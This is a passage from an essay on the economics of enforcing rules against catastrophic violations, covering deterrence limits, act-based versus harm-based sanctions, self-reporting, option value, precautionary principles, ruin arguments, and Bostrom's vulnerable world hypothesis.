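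Firms can also make themselves judgment proof on purpose, for example by how they borrow. The economists Che and Spier, who study this practice, cite New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose 41 percent in the 1990s and many victims couldn't collect the money courts had awarded them.

### The ceiling on deterrence

Punishment deters an offender who weighs gains against losses only if the probability of detection times the sanction exceeds the gain. The sanction can't exceed everything the offender has to lose, which limits deterrence.

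Suppose a potential violator has $1 billion to lose, counting both his property and the value he puts on staying out of prison. If a violation would gain him $50 million, the probability of losing it all has to be at least 5 percent to deter him. If it would gain him $500 million, the probability has to be at least 50 percent. If it would gain him $2 billion, and he would keep the gain even if punished, no probability is high enough, because even certain ruin would cost him only half of what he gained.

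Economists usually recommend larger fines when violations are less likely to be detected. According to an article on the legal reference site FindLaw, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, a formula that goes back to Bentham. If the harm is $1,000 and the authorities catch a quarter of violators, the fine should be $4,000. At the same detection rate, the fine for a $10 trillion harm should be $40 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces in a year.

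Punishment can work better than this suggests. The formula is meant to allow violations that do more good than harm, and at catastrophic stakes there aren't any. To stop a violation, the expected sanction only has to exceed the violator's gain. A technician who skips a containment step to get home an hour earlier gains very little, and the fear of losing his job may be enough to stop him, even if the step guards against a $10 trillion loss. Deterrence fails when the gain is very large or p is very small. If p is one in a million, the threat of losing $1 billion won't deter anyone who stands to gain more than $1,000.

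Some violators leave nothing for the authorities to trace, so the chance of punishing them is close to zero. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from the inability to pay, and find that the two affect behavior differently. A larger fine can offset a low chance of punishment if the offender has the money, but it has no effect on an offender who has nothing left to pay with. Fines therefore can't deter a violator who is both hard to find and unable to pay, because offsetting the low chance of finding him would require a larger fine than he could pay.

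Others don't respond to punishment, the extreme case being someone who expects to die in his own attack. Becker wrote that impulsive murderers and robbers probably pay little attention to the size of the penalty, and that the insane and the young are probably less affected than other offenders by what may happen to them later. (In a footnote, he cited his earlier work suggesting that irrational people may respond to prices as much as anyone else.) In his model, a weak response to punishment is a reason to punish such people less, since punishing them costs as much and deters fewer offenses. That is sensible for robbery, but when the offense could kill millions, it would be a strange reason for leniency unless the state had some other way of stopping them.

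A violation can also destroy the institution that would have punished it. People who plot a coup face punishment if they fail, but if they succeed they control the courts. A catastrophe that brought down the state, or killed everyone, would have the same effect. Sanctions that apply only after harm occurs are useless in these cases, however severe they are, because nobody is left to impose them. The state can still punish the plot, but only if it discovers the plot before it succeeds.

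### Before the act, after the act, or after the harm

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified the methods of law enforcement partly by when the state intervenes, an idea he developed in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can intervene before an act, as when it fences off a reservoir or refuses to let a nuclear plant operate. It can punish the act itself, whether or not harm follows, as when a court convicts someone who shot at another person and missed. Or it can wait until harm occurs and make the offender pay for it, as the law does with most accidents. Economists call the second method an act-based sanction and the third a harm-based sanction.

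Shavell illustrates the difference between punishing harm and punishing dangerous acts with an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000 and would gain the offender 50. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the gain, so nobody should do it. If the state punishes only harm, the offender has one chance in ten of paying, and the threat deters him only if he has at least 500 to lose. If the state always punishes the act, he needs to have only 50, which even a poor offender may have.

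This advantage grows as the act becomes less likely to cause harm. In the example of the $50 million gain, suppose one state punishes the act itself. It catches 5 percent of violators at the time, whether or not harm follows, and pursues nobody afterwards. Suppose another state punishes only harm and always traces a catastrophe to the person who caused it.

| Chance that a violation causes the catastrophe (q) | What the offender must have to lose if the state punishes only harm | What he must have to lose if the state punishes the act |
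|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $50,000 trillion | $1 billion |

Punishing a dangerous act works better than punishing the harm it causes whenever the act is more likely to be caught than to cause harm. For most catastrophic risks the chance of harm is small, so this condition is easy to meet. But it fails if violations are almost undetectable, and then neither kind of punishment is much use.

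Cost also affects whether it is better to prevent an act or punish the harm it causes. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than a ring of police officers waiting to arrest polluters, but putting an officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be, in Shavell's words, "absurdly expensive". Punishing only harm saves money because most dangerous acts never cause any. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to deal with every act that might lead to an accidental injury. This saving is a good reason to wait for harm as minor as a broken leg, but not for an epidemic.

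Shavell thinks the law broadly follows this logic. Governments regulate nuclear reactors, elevators and food in advance because an accident could do far more harm than the owner could pay for, or because victims might never find out who was responsible. They punish attempted crimes because criminals often have little money and often get away. They mostly leave careless driving and falling objects to lawsuits, because the victim usually knows who was responsible and that person can usually pay.

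Stopping an act partway through can also deter people from trying it. Friehe and Tabbach (2013), in *Preventive enforcement*, point out that an officer who interrupts a theft takes away the thief's gain as well as exposing him to punishment. Interruption can therefore deter people whom later punishment alone cannot. No punishment after the act could deter the offender with $1 billion to lose and $2 billion to gain. But if the authorities stop him with probability p, and he then loses the gain along with his $1 billion, the attempt isn't worth making once p exceeds two-thirds, which would be difficult but not impossible for a police force to achieve.

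### Getting violators to report themselves

Some violations leave time to limit the harm. A worker who has let a pathogen out of a sealed room may be the only person who knows, and for a few hours a quarantine might contain it. Society most needs him to report the release, but the threat of heavy punishment gives him a reason to hide it.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that the state can reward confession without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the authorities catch one violator in ten. A violator who keeps quiet expects to pay $100,000. If the state charges $100,000, or slightly less, to anyone who comes forward, violators will report themselves, and the violation still costs them about $100,000, so no more people commit it than before. Violators who dislike risk are also better off, because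 they pay a known amount. American law already works roughly this way in places. A firm that releases hazardous substances risks fines or imprisonment for failing to report the release, and a driver who flees an accident usually commits a crime by doing so.

The main advantage of self-reporting in their model is that the authorities don't have to inspect people who have already confessed. This saves few inspections when violations are rare. If 20 firms in 1,000 break a rule and confess, and the authorities inspect a tenth of the rest, self-reporting cuts inspections from 100 to 98. When a violation could be catastrophic, the better argument for self-reporting is that it can help contain the harm.

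In the running example, a violation with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss does $10 billion of expected harm. If a prompt report lets the authorities cut that chance to one in 10,000, each report is worth $9 billion. The state should be willing to charge violators who report themselves much less than Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies, if the lower charge brings in reports from people who doubt the state's promises or think that nobody will catch them. Lower charges also encourage some extra violations, each of which does $1 billion of expected harm even if it is reported. The discount is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than nine extra violations for each extra report.

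For self-reporting to work, the violator has to report the breach before any harm appears, because by the time harm appears it may be too late to contain it. He also has to know that he has broken the rule. A saboteur who wants the catastrophe won't report anything.

Shavell suggests paying larger rewards to whistleblowers, especially those inside organizations, who often see violations that no inspector would find. This raises p, the probability of detection, and therefore the ceiling, without hiring more police. Larger rewards also give people a reason to invent violations, so the state has to be able to check their reports.

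Regulators can also reward firms for obeying. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2024) examines a regulated industry in which firms can comply, violate the rules or stay out altogether, and a strong record of compliance brings some benefit. A firm that would lose such a reward by violating has more at stake. If the firm with $1 billion to lose would also forfeit a license renewal worth $1.5 billion, an 80 percent chance of detection would deter it from a violation that would gain it $2 billion.

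Adding rewards also changes some standard conclusions about punishment. In Becker's model, a high fine can substitute for frequent inspection. Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov find that the two can work better together, that more frequent audits may cost less overall, and that the largest possible fine may not be the best one. They also find that raising the rate of compliance can leave society worse off, even when deterrence starts out too low.

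That last finding is a useful warning where a single violation could be disastrous, because the danger depends on the number of violations rather than the share of firms that comply. Suppose ten firms handle a dangerous material and two of them break the rules. A generous reward for good behavior attracts 30 more firms, and now four of the 40 break the rules. The compliance rate has risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the number of violations has doubled. For an activity this dangerous, it may be best to have fewer firms taking part.

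### When the state knows less than the actor

A serious difficulty with early intervention is that the state often knows less about an act than the person doing it. Shavell gives the example of a live electrical wire left exposed. If the state doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on the wire, it can't tell how severely to punish the act. If it waits until someone gets hurt, it can see how bad the injury is and set the penalty to match. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) makes the general point that the authorities need to know only how much harm an act did to set a strict harm-based sanction, but also need to know how likely the harm was to set an act-based one.

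Prevention is even harder for authorities, because they have to judge acts that nobody has committed yet. If the police don't know which people carrying guns will threaten someone, they can stop the threats in advance only by stopping everyone from carrying guns. The worse their information, the more harmless activity they have to forbid, which adds to the losses from prevention. Shavell notes that fire codes cover sprinklers and exit signs, which a regulator can easily judge, but not how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. He concludes by proposing less regulation in general and more use of fines for harm and taxes on expected harm.

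This is a strong argument about hotels. It is weaker where the harm is catastrophic, since nobody can afford to wait and see.

The authorities also need less information than the objection assumes. Shavell considers an act that gains the offender $1,000 and does $1 million of harm. If a court sets the fine equal to the gain but underestimates the gain at $950, the offender still profits by $50. If the court bases the fine on the harm instead, it can underestimate the harm by a factor of 100 and still deter him. So a regulator who doesn't know whether q is one in 100 or one in 10,000 may still be able to set an adequate sanction, as long as the offender can pay it and the expected harm far exceeds the gain in either case.

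To stop dangerous acts early, the regulator has to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell points out that early intervention is attractive when the state knows more than the public, as it might about an insecticide that causes cancer. With a new technology, the developers often know more than the state and are the first to learn what could go wrong, if anyone does. Requiring permission helps somewhat, because applicants have to explain what they plan to do and why it is safe. But they also have a strong incentive to leave out the worst risks, and an official who knows less may not notice.

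### The violations that prevention misses

Prevention doesn't stop everything either. People climb fences and forge permits, and a waterworks employee with a key can get past the fence around a reservoir.

The violation rate is the number of attempts a year times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose ten people a year attempt the violation that does $10 trillion of harm. To reach the optimal rate of 0.00316 a year, the barrier has to stop all but about one attempt in 3,200. Two barriers that each fail one time in 100 would be enough if they failed independently, since only one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. But if one of the ten people is an insider who can open both, there will be about one violation a year, and adding a third barrier that the insider can open won't help.

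Punishment still helps, because halving the number of attempts halves the number of violations. The fear of prison may deter an insider whom no lock can stop. Shavell gives a similar reason for using regulation and lawsuits together against fires. Regulation makes a restaurant with few assets install sprinklers, and the threat of a lawsuit makes a richer one clear away oily rags that no inspector would find.

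Better methods of prevention also lower the optimal rate of violations. If locks and permits achieved the same results as policing at a quarter of the cost, K in the worked example's formula for prevention cost would fall from $100 million to $25 million. The optimal rate would then fall from one violation in 316 years to about one in 632, and the combined cost of harm and prevention would fall from $63.2 billion a year to $31.6 billion. Even with this improvement, the chance of a violation over a century would be about 15 percent.

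## The case for precaution when harm cannot be undone

Somebody has to decide which acts to forbid before the authorities can enforce the rules with locks, permits or punishment. With a new material or technology, nobody may know yet which acts are dangerous, though they might know in a few years. Two economics papers published in 1974 showed that the prospect of learning more can be a reason to wait if going ahead might do irreversible harm.

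In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities whose environmental costs are uncertain. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) retells their example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they keep the forest and regret it, they can still allow logging later, but they can't undo the logging if they regret that. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

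### A two-period example

Suppose an activity yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is hazardous, in which case permitting it for any length of time causes an irreversible loss of 150. A study during the first period would show whether it is hazardous.

| Policy | Result if safe (90 percent) | Result if hazardous (10 percent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
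| Wait, learn, and permit only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and permit anyway | 10 | −140 | −5 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as permitting the activity now. A planner who works with averages would permit it now, because it brings in 20 and the hazard causes an average loss of 15, for a net gain of 5. By waiting, the authorities give up 10 in the first period but never permit the activity if it is hazardous.

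This advantage comes entirely from the study. Without it, authorities who wait face the same risk in the second period for half the gain, so they would refuse permission and gain nothing. Permitting now would then be best. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its book on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, also says that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. The study also has to be fairly good. If it produces no false alarms but misses some hazards, waiting beats permitting now only if it detects more than about 71 percent of them.

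Irreversibility matters here separately from the size of the loss. Suppose instead that a hazardous activity does 75 of harm in each period, and the authorities can stop it after the first. Permitting it for both periods, whatever they learn after the first, would still be worth 5. Permitting it now and stopping it if it proves hazardous would be worth 11.5, which is better than waiting. When the authorities can halt the damage, trying an activity is a good way to learn about it.

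Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild relative of corn that turned up in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. The plant is perennial, while farmers must replant ordinary corn every year. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural. If developers had cleared the area earlier, the plant would have been lost before anyone knew its value.

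Option value is easy to overstate. Fisher and Krutilla define it as the gain from being able to learn, given that one doesn't develop now. In the two-period example it is 9, because authorities who have already decided to wait get 9 with the study and nothing without it. But authorities still deciding whether to wait could get 5 by permitting now, so the study improves their best available result by only 4, from 5 to 9. Economists who study business investment use another measure, which Traeger (2013), in *What’s the Option?*, distinguishes from the environmental one.

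A positive option value also doesn't guarantee that waiting is best. If the activity yielded 15 a period, permitting it now would be worth 15 and waiting only 13.5. The argument can also fail when the authorities choose how much of an activity to allow, rather than whether to allow it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors caution more widely than economists had generally recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

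### Learning from violations

Waiting requires enforcement, because somebody may go ahead illegally. In the two-period example, a violation during the first period causes an average loss of 15, not counting any gain to the violator. Waiting is worth only 4 more than permitting, so a ban stops being worthwhile once the chance of a violation exceeds about 27 percent, even if policing costs nothing.

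The same reasoning applies to choosing a violation rate. A city can learn from its burglaries that it needs more police, but after an irreversible catastrophe it is too late to correct the rate.

Sunstein quotes three conditions that Fisher set for option value: uncertainty about costs and benefits, some prospect that the uncertainty will shrink with time, and an irreversible alternative. Dangerous violations clearly involve uncertainty and irreversibility. It is less clear that the uncertainty will shrink with time, because people usually learn how dangerous something is from the harm it does.

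A regulator can learn part of that lesson from near misses instead. In the laboratory case, suppose each step towards an epidemic (a pathogen escapes, infects someone, then spreads) has a one in ten chance. Then q is one in 1,000 and, with a $10 trillion loss, the optimal rate is again one violation a decade. In a century there would be ten violations, about one escape and probably no infections. The regulator would learn a little about how often pathogens escape and almost nothing about how often an infection spreads. If half of all infections spread, rather than a tenth, q would be five times as high and the optimal rate would be one violation every 22 years, but the century's record would probably look the same.

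Strict enforcement slows learning about the risks. At 100 violations a year, the regulator would see about ten escapes and one infection every year. It would soon have good estimates of the chances of escape and infection, but there would also be an epidemic about once a decade.

The regulator can learn only from the near misses it hears about. If it detects one violation in ten, then ten violations over a century give it one case to study. Lower penalties for people who report themselves therefore give the regulator more information, as well as more time to contain the harm.

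Even a well-documented near miss is hard to interpret. An escape that infects nobody is evidence that pathogens get out, but also weak evidence that escaped pathogens do no harm, and the laboratory's director has an interest in stressing the harmlessness. The steps may also share a cause. If a staff shortage leaves a door unsealed and also delays the quarantine, a regulator who estimates the chance of each failure separately and multiplies them will underestimate q.

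Regulators can avoid some of these problems by testing each step deliberately, for instance by releasing a harmless microbe to see whether the seals hold. Like the study in the two-period example, such tests provide information without risking the catastrophe. They are less useful against a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to test.

### Sunstein's two principles

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, turned option value into a rule for regulators, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, regulators should pay for an option to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or likely it is. His 2008 paper compares this with buying land that contains gold when mining it would cost too much. The buyer may never dig, but can if the cost falls.

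Sunstein also proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for it:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future.
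- Regulators may face uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, rather than risk, where somebody can.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can accept the points about misjudgment and political delay, since both describe mistakes. A regulator who multiplies q by H correctly and ignores the next election has already corrected for them, so an extra margin of safety would correct for them twice. Missing probabilities are a better reason to depart from the cost-benefit calculation, though they won't persuade someone who thinks every budget already implies a probability.

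The word "irreversible" also needs care, because in a sense every loss is irreversible. Sunstein points out that someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. A lost wisdom tooth is also gone forever, but that doesn't justify special precautions. Sunstein thinks environmentalists who stress irreversibility have two other ideas in mind.

Irreversible harm can involve a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, people don't regard the loss as equivalent to any sum of money, however large. Sunstein doesn't claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and he says their uniqueness doesn't imply any particular policy.

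Learning weakens only one of these reasons for cautious enforcement. Once regulators know how likely a violation is to cause a catastrophe, they gain nothing by waiting to find out, but what the catastrophe would destroy is still just as irreplaceable.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments and campaigners have written many versions of the precautionary principle, which differ greatly in what they require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two of the best known.

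At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This principle is weak because it rules out only one excuse for inaction, applies only to serious or irreversible threats, and calls only for cost-effective measures.

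About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They didn't require the threat to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

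A government could follow the Rio text and still permit the activity that yields 15 a period, because the gain outweighs the risk. Under the Wingspread text, the developer would have to show that the activity is safe, and a 10 percent chance of a hazard would presumably be too high whatever the yield.

Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense when they know more than the state, but they must be able to meet it. If they have to prove that no harm is possible, they will fail even when the activity is safe, and the rule effectively bans anything new.

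### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid the precautions they demand. Fossil fuels contribute to climate change, so a precautionary government should burn less of them. It might then build more nuclear plants, as supporters of nuclear power in China have urged, but these bring their own irreversible dangers. Doing without the electricity would also threaten people's health. A government that had to avoid every such threat couldn't choose any of these options, including doing nothing.

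Even rules meant for cautious people can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. On one theory the treatment works, on another the lake will recover without it, and on a third the lake will die either way. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5. Hansson favors maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Under maximin the lake should not be treated, because the worst result is a loss of 17 with treatment and 12 without. Under minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest possible regret in the worst case, it should be treated. The regret is 5 if the treatment turns out to be useless, but 7 (12 minus 5) if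 the lake is left untreated when treatment would have saved it.

Defenders of precaution have replied with narrower principles. Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Without these conditions, maximin can be extremely cautious. If the activity in the two-period example yielded 70 a period, permitting it now would be worth 125 and waiting would be worth 63. Under maximin, waiting would still be the better choice, because the worst result of waiting is zero, whereas permitting could bring a loss of 10.

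Gardiner's version works well when refusing is safe. The authorities can forbid a risky experiment and lose little if it would only satisfy curiosity. But if the experiment might produce a vaccine against the next pandemic, forbidding it could also end in disaster. Then no option guarantees an acceptable result, and his principle doesn't determine whether to allow the experiment.

David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and Per Sandin's calls for doing what a cautious person would do. Both are sensible ways to avoid paralysis. But Resnik counts cost-effectiveness as part of what makes a measure reasonable, so cost still affects the decision, and Sandin leaves much of the decision to judgment. Formal results in decision theory also suggest that precautionary principles can conflict with other plausible requirements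 of rational choice.

Precautions can also be irreversible. A factory that installs pollution controls can't recover the money if they prove unnecessary. In the two-period example, suppose skilled workers leave during the wait and restarting the activity costs 5. Waiting is then worth 4.5 instead of 9, slightly less than permitting the activity now. Writing about climate change, Fisher said it isn't clear in the abstract whether these considerations favor controlling emissions sooner or later. Some economists have concluded that they favor spending less on controls for now.

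Sunstein proposes comparing the irreversible losses on both sides, and he judged that those from climate change justified greater investment in cutting emissions worldwide. The comparison is often easier when a violation could kill billions of people, since a society can eventually earn back money wasted on precautions. It is harder when the precaution also causes deaths, for instance by delaying a medicine, because those deaths are irreversible too.

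### Why option value stops short of zero

Arrow and Fisher concluded that uncertainty will in important cases call for "some restriction of the activity", which is much less than a ban. Fisher and Krutilla reached a similar result for land that can be divided. The prospect of learning increases the share that authorities should preserve, but it doesn't always require them to preserve all of it.

In the running example, we can add option value, the value of the choices a catastrophe would take away, to the catastrophe loss, H, if H doesn't already include it. Suppose each violation is certain to cause the $10 trillion loss, and the lost choices add another $5 trillion. The optimal rate then falls from one violation in 316 years to one in 387. If the lost choices instead raise the total loss to $40 trillion, the rate falls to one in 632 years. No finite addition brings the rate to zero as long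 as prevention costs K/n.

Option value can justify a temporary ban on an activity, as it does in the first period of the two-period example. But the authorities gain 9 by waiting only because they can permit the activity later if it proves safe. If they would forbid it whatever the study found, they would gain nothing by waiting, so a permanent ban on an activity that may be safe needs a different argument.

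## The case for tolerating no violations at all

People who would tolerate no violations, even after the authorities have studied the danger for a long time, rely mainly on two arguments. First, a risk that looks small in any one year adds up to near certainty if society runs it for long enough. Second, a few people would cause a catastrophe whatever the punishment, and some technologies might let any one of them do it.

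### How small risks add up

The optimum in the running example is one catastrophe in 316 years (0.00316 a year). At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27 percent over a century and, if the rate never changes, 96 percent over a thousand years.

These figures add nothing for a society that loses $10 trillion and recovers, because the cost-benefit calculation already includes $31.6 billion a year for such losses, however many occur. But if the first catastrophe destroys the society, no one will be left to benefit from the money it saved on prevention.

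Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call a catastrophic, irreversible loss "ruin". The standard case is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Anyone who keeps taking the same tiny risk of ruin will, with probability one, eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is about 1 percent after 100 rounds, 63 percent after 10,000 and over 99 percent after 50,000.

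They object to the reasoning that approves each round. If a one in 10,000 risk is acceptable today because the benefits are large, it will be just as acceptable tomorrow. A long series of such decisions amounts to accepting near-certain ruin, even though nobody ever decides to accept it. They conclude that policymakers must treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

They then add an argument about the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Unlike the argument about repeated risks, this one depends on refusing to assign the loss any finite value.

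Taleb and colleagues apply this argument only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident, though it can be terrible, is mostly local and well studied. They would ban risks of ruin outright, and they include genetically modified crops because, they argue, modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones and nobody can then separate them. Under this rule, once someone classes a risk as ruinous, its probability no longer matters, so the whole dispute is over whether the risk is genuinely ruinous.

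### A rate that falls over time

The near certainty of ruin depends on the risk never falling. If the yearly rates of catastrophe over a period add up to T, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−T). The chance of a catastrophe ever happening therefore stays below one as long as the rates for all future years add up to a finite number.

| How the rate changes from 0.00316 a year | Chance within 100 years | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance ever |
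|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 27% | 96% | Certain |
| Halves in 20 years, then in 40 more, then in 80 more, and so on | 11% | 22% | Certain |
| Falls by 1 percent a year | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Halves every 20 years | 8% | 9% | 9% |

Catastrophe is not certain if the rate falls steadily, even by 1 percent a year. But if each halving takes twice as long as the one before, the rate approaches zero too slowly and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

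The cost-benefit rule sometimes makes the optimal rate of violations fall steadily by itself. That rate is √(K/h), so it falls whenever h, the harm per violation, grows faster than K, the cost of holding violations to one a year. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year and the loss from a catastrophe grows with it. If K stays the same, the optimal rate falls by about 1 percent a year, and the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is 27 percent. But prevention is largely labor, and wages rise with the economy. If K also grows by 2 percent a year, the optimal rate stays at one violation every 316 years, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

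So the reply to the ruin argument needs a reason why the value of safety would grow faster than its cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They ask under what conditions a government that trades safety against consumption would reduce the risk of extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss, quickly enough.

In their model, technology grows steadily and determines the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things like pandemic detection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

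δ = d × Aᵅ × xᵝ

where A is the level of technology, d is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the danger responds to technology and to the share consumed. Technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does nothing, since α is above zero. But β is larger than α, which means that a society can always become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

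While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the danger rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give up consumption, and the danger eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

Whether the danger falls fast enough depends on γ, the rate at which extra dollars lose their value as people get richer, which Martin and Pindyck call η. The planner weighs the gain from consuming 1 percent more against the extra danger multiplied by the value of everything a catastrophe would end. If γ is above 1, that gain shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The planner then accepts less and less danger, and the yearly chance of catastrophe eventually falls by a steady percentage. The yearly chances add up to a finite total, so humanity may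 survive indefinitely.

If γ is exactly 1, the danger falls too slowly, as in the second row of the table. If γ is below 1, the danger settles at a constant level. In both cases catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the planner has made no mistake. Survival therefore depends on γ exceeding 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates that it does.

They also simulate the model with a growth rate of 2 percent, a γ of 1.5 and a present danger of 0.1 percent a year. The danger rises for about 25 years and then declines, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Their formulas imply that, in the long run, the danger falls by 0.4 percent a year and consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2. The share of output that people consume halves about every 58 years, so nearly all output eventually goes to safety. This policy is far stricter than any country's,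 but it still falls short of zero tolerance.

A 35 percent chance of extinction is hard to accept as the best available result. That figure comes partly from the planner's discount rate of 2 percent a year, which makes the distant future count for little. Halving the discount rate would eventually cut the danger at any given level of technology by about 43 percent. Some danger would remain, because in this model zero danger requires zero consumption, which the planner never chooses.

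The reassuring half of the result also depends on favorable assumptions. It requires β to be larger than α. Otherwise, safety spending couldn't keep up with technology, and only a collapse in consumption would prevent the catastrophe. It also assumes that the planner responds correctly to the danger at every moment, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that real governments do far too little about it.

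Whether it is safer to stop developing technology altogether depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from technologies that already exist, the present risk would continue forever after development stopped, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Stopping is the safest course if the danger comes from the experiments that produce new technologies. A government that wants to eliminate the risk therefore has to know which kind it faces, and most dangerous fields probably contain both.

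Even a world without violations would not last forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000. If the true rate were close to that, the chance of extinction from natural disasters would be 63 percent over 870,000 years. Eventual ruin can't be a decisive objection to a small violation rate if it would also happen at a rate of zero. But a lower rate still delays ruin, for example from an average of 316 years to an average of 100,000.

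### People whom no threat deters

Risks add up across people as well as across years. Even well-run countries have some murders, because a few people commit them despite the threat of prison. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology let such people destroy cities, or more.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were gray because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban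 physics research and confiscate batteries, but somebody would rediscover the method or leak it, and people would hide the materials they needed. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

A vulnerable world, in Bostrom's definition, is one where technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means roughly the present state of affairs:

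- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most widely condemned crimes virtually impossible.
- No institution reliably solves the most serious problems of cooperation between states.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion of 8 billion people) or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

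Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and in three of them a single act can be enough.

| Kind of vulnerability | Example | Can one act be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy (Type-1) | Five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a deadly pathogen | Yes, if one release can kill billions; no, if each attack destroys one city |
| Powerful actors gain by causing destruction (Type-2a) | A country can launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation | Yes |
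| Many people each do a little harm (Type-2b) | The climate is several times more sensitive to emissions than it is | No |
| A technology has a hidden danger (Type-0) | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter | Yes, and nobody intends it |

Stricter enforcement doesn't help prevent every kind of catastrophe. An approved experiment could destroy the planet without anyone breaking a rule, because the calculation that persuaded regulators to permit it could contain an error. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. And when a government gains by striking first, its own police can't be relied on to stop it. The argument for tolerating no violations is strongest when a small group can release something that kills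 billions.

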